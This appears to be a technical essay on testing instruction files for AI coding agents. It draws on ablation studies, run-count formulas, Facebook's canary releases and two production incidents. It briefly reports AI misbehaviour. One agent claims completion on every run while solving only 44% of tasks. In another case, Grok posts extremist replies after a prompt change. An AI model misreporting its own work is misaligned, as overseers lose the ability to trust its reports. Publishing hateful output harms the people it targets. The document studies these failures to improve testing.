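In 2,129 cases (21.3%), the server passed its tests and logged nothing about the error. The researchers read the code to find out why. In 58.3% of these cases, the planted value was actually valid, such as "OFF" where the server accepts capitals. In 21.5%, the tests never used the setting or never checked its effect. In the other 20.2%, the server had silently changed the value, for example by reading "10O" (ending in the letter O) as 10.

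A passing result is just as ambiguous for an instruction. The outdated line in cog seemed harmless in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, but none of the tasks needed it. A test of an instruction has to include a task that needs that instruction.

### Gradual release at Facebook

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes how the company checked thousands of configuration changes a day, using up to four safeguards for each. Validators written by developers ran first, and a colleague reviewed the change as if it were code. Changes that affected the website then went through automatic tests in an isolated copy of the site. Finally, a canary test tried the new setting on a small part of the live system to catch errors that appear only there.

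A canary test ran in several phases, such as first on 20 servers and then on a cluster of thousands. Each phase had a numerical condition for passing. For example, the click-through rate of users on servers with the new setting could be no more than a set percentage below that of other users. If the condition failed, the tool restored the old setting. The canary test took about ten minutes, while sending an approved change to hundreds of thousands of servers took under five seconds.

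Facebook released new features even more slowly. A feature typically went first to the engineers who had built it, then to 1%, 10% and 100% of employees, then to 5% of users in one region, and finally, in steps, to everyone.

A ten-minute test is too short to reveal some faults. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a review of the paper of the same title, gives the example of a memory leak, which builds up slowly. The review also questions whether monitoring one application would reveal damage to another.

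The company, now called Meta, still works this way. According to Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, more than 99% of its services get settings through this system, which handles several sets of changes per second at peak times. Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026) describes canary tests and gradual release as current practice, and says machine learning now helps reduce false alerts and find the change that caused a fault.

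### Agents with and without an instruction file

The simplest test of an instruction file is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes. Three studies from 2026 removed the whole file, and their results appear to conflict.

Lulla and colleagues, in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, ran Codex on 124 pull requests from ten repositories, with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, median running time was about 29% lower and the agent produced about 17% fewer output tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues, in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran a larger comparison that included both developer-written and model-generated files. They found no general gain in the share of tasks solved, and the cost of running the models rose by over 20%.

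Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to explain the contradiction by running two agents on the same projects. The tasks were 17 past pull requests from three Python repositories, and an agent succeeded if its code passed the original pull request's tests, which it never saw. Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 15 of the tasks, and Codex, with GPT-5.5, attempted all 17. Each agent ran each of its tasks three times in each of three conditions.

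| What the agent received | Claude Code solved | Codex solved |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction file | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| The full AGENTS.md | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| A set of pages to open when needed | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

The differences are small, but the study is also small. Khatri estimates by simulation that an experiment of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. On most tasks, agents also either passed every time or failed every time, whatever they received, so only a few tasks could have shown a difference.

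Khatri attributes four near misses to mistakes of design or logic by the agent, which no fact in an AGENTS.md would have prevented. When Khatri repeated two of these tasks with and without the file, adding it didn't make the agent succeed at either.

The file did seem to change how Claude Code worked in one project. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per task instead of 3.67, and finished about 23% sooner. Only a handful of tasks support this result and Khatri found it after the fact, so it could be chance. But it suggests that a file saves more time when it includes a warning about something slow that the agent would otherwise do repeatedly.

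Khatri suggests that the earlier studies may have disagreed because they used different agents. An instruction file can change the success rate only on tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, and six of the 15 tasks both agents attempted were borderline in this way for only one agent. Khatri may be right, but the studies also measured different costs. Lulla and colleagues counted time and output. The cost of running a model also includes its input, and the harness sends the instruction file again in every round, so an agent can finish sooner, write less and still cost more. Khatri also attributes the savings Lulla and colleagues found to the mechanics of adding text to the prompt. This is less convincing, because a longer prompt would not by itself make an agent faster.

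The studies agree fairly well that a typical instruction file makes little difference to whether the code works. This measure is narrow because tests of the finished code don't check how the agent produced it. An agent could ignore "Install packages with pnpm, never npm", along with every rule about commit messages and permission, and still pass every test.

### What a single revised rule changes

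In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested individual rules. They compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills, which a harness loads on demand. The maintainers had changed at least one rule or procedure in 55% of the skills.

For rules that named a specific command, path or identifier, the researchers built tests:

1. They took a line that a maintainer had added, such as one telling the agent to read a certain index file.
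2. A model wrote a realistic request that needed the rule but didn't mention it.
3. Other models answered the request with only the skill's name and description, with the old version, or with the new version.
4. A program checked whether the answer contained the text the rule required.

With the new version, the share of answers that complied rose by an average of 41 percentage points across 16 models. This measure is lenient, since a model can pass by repeating a name it has just read, so the researchers also gave 80 tasks to agents that could run commands and checked whether each agent took the required action. People who didn't know which version each agent had received judged the finished work of three of the agents.

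| Agent's model | Action taken: no skill text | Old version | New version | Work judged correct: old, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 32% | 42% | 58% | 36%, 50% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 40% | 42% | 62% | 39%, 49% |
| Devstral Small | 34% | 44% | 80% | Not judged |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 62% | 81% | 60%, 65% |

The agents' actions improved more than their results, and Sonnet 4.5's gain in correct work could be due to chance. These figures are for agents that already had the whole skill in the prompt, as they would an instruction file. When agents had to decide whether to open the skill, about half of the gain in actions remained.

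A revision usually changes many lines, so the researchers also tested the added rule on its own. Adding only that rule to the old version produced about two thirds of the revision's full effect on answers, while adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect. The gain came mostly from rules that named something the old version had not mentioned.

Deleting a rule lowered compliance by 27 to 33 points, depending on the model. The drop was only 12 points when the deleted line was a duplicate, which fits Chakrabarti's warning that removing one of two overlapping lines can be misleading.

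These gains look inconsistent with Khatri's results, but the tasks were different. Khatri took pull requests as they came, while Wang and colleagues wrote every request so that it needed the rule. In ordinary work the need is less common. They estimate that only 25% of later commits touching a skill's files, or the paths its rule names, needed the added rule. If the rule has no effect on the rest, the 23-point average gain in actions shrinks to about 6 points:

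0.25 × 0.23 ≈ 0.06

### A test for one line

A team can use the same method on its own instruction file. For "Store fares as whole cents" in the ferry-booking project, the test might go like this:

1. Write a task that needs the rule without hinting at it, such as "Add a half-price fare for children".
2. Make two copies of the project that are identical except that one instruction file lacks the line.
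3. Run the agent several times on each copy, always in a new session and with the same versions of the model and harness. Check the log to confirm that the instruction file loaded.
4. Record what the agent did as well as whether it succeeded. Here a program can check whether the new code stores fares as whole numbers, and hidden tests can check whether children pay the right amount.
5. Repeat with a task that doesn't need the rule, such as changing the text on the home page.

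The last step catches rules that agents apply too widely. In the skills experiment, six models used the rule's command or path 2 to 6 points more often on requests that didn't need it.

The comparison has four simple outcomes:

| With the line | Without the line | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Disobeys | The line works |
| Obeys | Obeys | The line is unnecessary for this task, or something else in the project has the same effect |
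| Disobeys | Disobeys | The line needs rewriting or a program to enforce it |
| Disobeys | Obeys | The line confuses the agent, or the check is wrong |

Instructions commonly make no detectable difference, either because the model already complies without being told or because it ignores them. Wang and colleagues found 55 rules that lengthened the prompt with no detectable gain for at least half of the models. The models already complied with 27 of these rules and ignored the other 28.

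An agent's report that it has finished is a poor measure of success. In a set of 1,750 runs described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks. Automatic checks can also be wrong. When people reviewed a sample of the answers about skills, they found that nearly all the answers the automatic check had accepted were compliant, but that it had rejected about a fifth to a quarter of the compliant answers.

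### How many runs a test needs

An agent can do the same task differently each time, so a few runs are weak evidence of whether an instruction works. If an agent obeys a rule in 90% of runs, and a developer rewords the rule and tests it ten times, there is about a 26% chance that the agent will obey it in eight runs or fewer, even if the new wording is just as good.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the change the team wants to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates of adherence and p̄ their average. The number of runs for each version is approximately

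n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 90% to 80%, p̄ is 0.85 and

n = [1.96 × 0.505 + 0.84 × 0.5]² / 0.1² ≈ 199

The team would need 199 runs with each version, or 398 in all. Larger changes need far fewer:

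| Change in adherence | Runs for each version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 686 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 44% to 80% | 28 |

The last row is the change for Devstral Small in the skills experiment. A small test can therefore show that a new rule works, but showing that an edit did no harm takes a large test.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If all 199 runs use the task about children's fares, the result applies only to that task. It is better to spread the runs over many tasks and have both versions attempt each one. Jarmak recommends comparing such results task by task, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

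Testing every line this way is impractical for most teams. A file with 39 instructions would need 39 × 398 = 15,522 runs, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, about two of the 39 tests would show a change that isn't there. It makes more sense to test the few rules that would cause serious harm if broken and that a program can't enforce.

The team also has to decide how reliably the agent must obey a rule. An agent that obeys a rule in 90% of runs will almost certainly obey it at least once in five attempts, but it will obey it in all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The chance that it obeys every time matters more for a rule such as "Ask before adding a new dependency", because a single violation can cause damage.

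### Why a model update means testing again

A test result describes one combination of text, model and harness. A new model may obey a rule that the old one ignored, or do the right thing without being told, which makes the rule unnecessary. It may also resolve a contradiction differently, as the two models in Mason's test did.

Wang and colleagues found that older and newer models from the same family gained about equally, on average, from an added rule, and that differences of more than about eight points were unlikely. But an average over 300 rules can stay the same while some rules become more effective and others less, and a team depends on particular rules. Models also differed in how often they acted on a rule once the agent had opened the skill and the rule was visible. Sonnet 4.5 then took the required action in 88% of runs, compared with 61% for Qwen 3.5-27B.

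A harness update can matter as much. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, kept the model fixed across 35 releases of a harness. Token use per task rose by more than 70%, but the share of tasks solved did not increase significantly.

Teams can reduce the work of testing by storing the tasks, the copies of the project and the checks with the code. To repeat a test after an update, they then only have to run it again.

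### Using disagreement to find unclear instructions

Running the same test on several models can also reveal vague wording. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this with the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. They generated situations in which two values conflict, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers. Answers from twelve models from four companies differed substantially in more than 70,000 of these situations.

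The researchers then tested OpenAI's models against the company's Model Spec. In situations where those models disagreed strongly, frequent violations of the document were 5 to 13 times as common as elsewhere. In some of these situations the document's principles contradicted each other, and in others it left gaps, so very different answers all seemed to comply. Three models that judged whether answers complied agreed only moderately, which also suggests that the text was open to interpretation.

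Nobody seems to have tried this method on instruction files, but it should transfer. If three models receive "keep functions small" and produce functions of 10, 40 and 90 lines, the team should probably state a number. The method is best used to choose which lines a person should reread, because it can't prove that an instruction is clear or unclear. Outputs may differ because one model is less capable or worse at following instructions, and models with similar training may all misread an instruction in the same way.

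### Two changes that went wrong in production

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it published antisemitic and other extremist replies for about 16 hours. According to xAI's public account, the model itself had not changed. An update to other code had added a set of discontinued instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI removed lines one at a time to find the cause and blamed three of them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering.

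Reviewing the prompt that xAI intended to use would not have prevented this, because the model received a different one. A canary test might have prevented it if xAI had first applied the update to a small share of replies and monitored them for extremist content. The company noticed the problem only after the replies were public.

Anthropic's case was much less dramatic and harder to detect. In April 2026 the company partly attributed a series of complaints about the quality of Claude Code to a new line in the system prompt. To make the model less wordy, the line limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Anthropic tested the change for several weeks, found no problem, and released it on 16 April. After users complained, it ran a broader set of tests, removing individual lines to see their effect, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance from the new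 line. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

A drop that small is hard to detect in advance. If a model solved 60% of tasks before a change and 57% after it, detecting the difference would take about 4,200 runs of each version, according to the formula above. The choice of tests also mattered, since the first set had shown no decline. Anthropic said it would test every change to the prompt more broadly and release risky changes gradually.

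### Staged release for a small team

An edit to a project's instruction file normally reaches every developer who downloads the latest code. A team could instead give the new version to half of its developers first and use executable checks to compare the number of violations in each half.

The difficulty is collecting enough data. Suppose 20 developers each run ten sessions a day, half of them have the new file, and a quarter of the sessions involve the changed rule. Each version then gets 25 useful sessions a day, so collecting 199 for each takes about eight working days. In practice it would take longer, because sessions by the same developer on the same part of the code are not independent. Facebook's canary tests could finish in ten minutes because thousands of servers were handling live traffic.

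Withdrawing a bad instruction is also less effective than restoring an old setting. The servers went back to their earlier behaviour when Facebook's tool restored a setting, but code that agents wrote under a bad instruction file stays in the project after a team restores the old file, and later agents may copy it. Recording the instruction file's version with each agent commit would at least help the team find the code to review.
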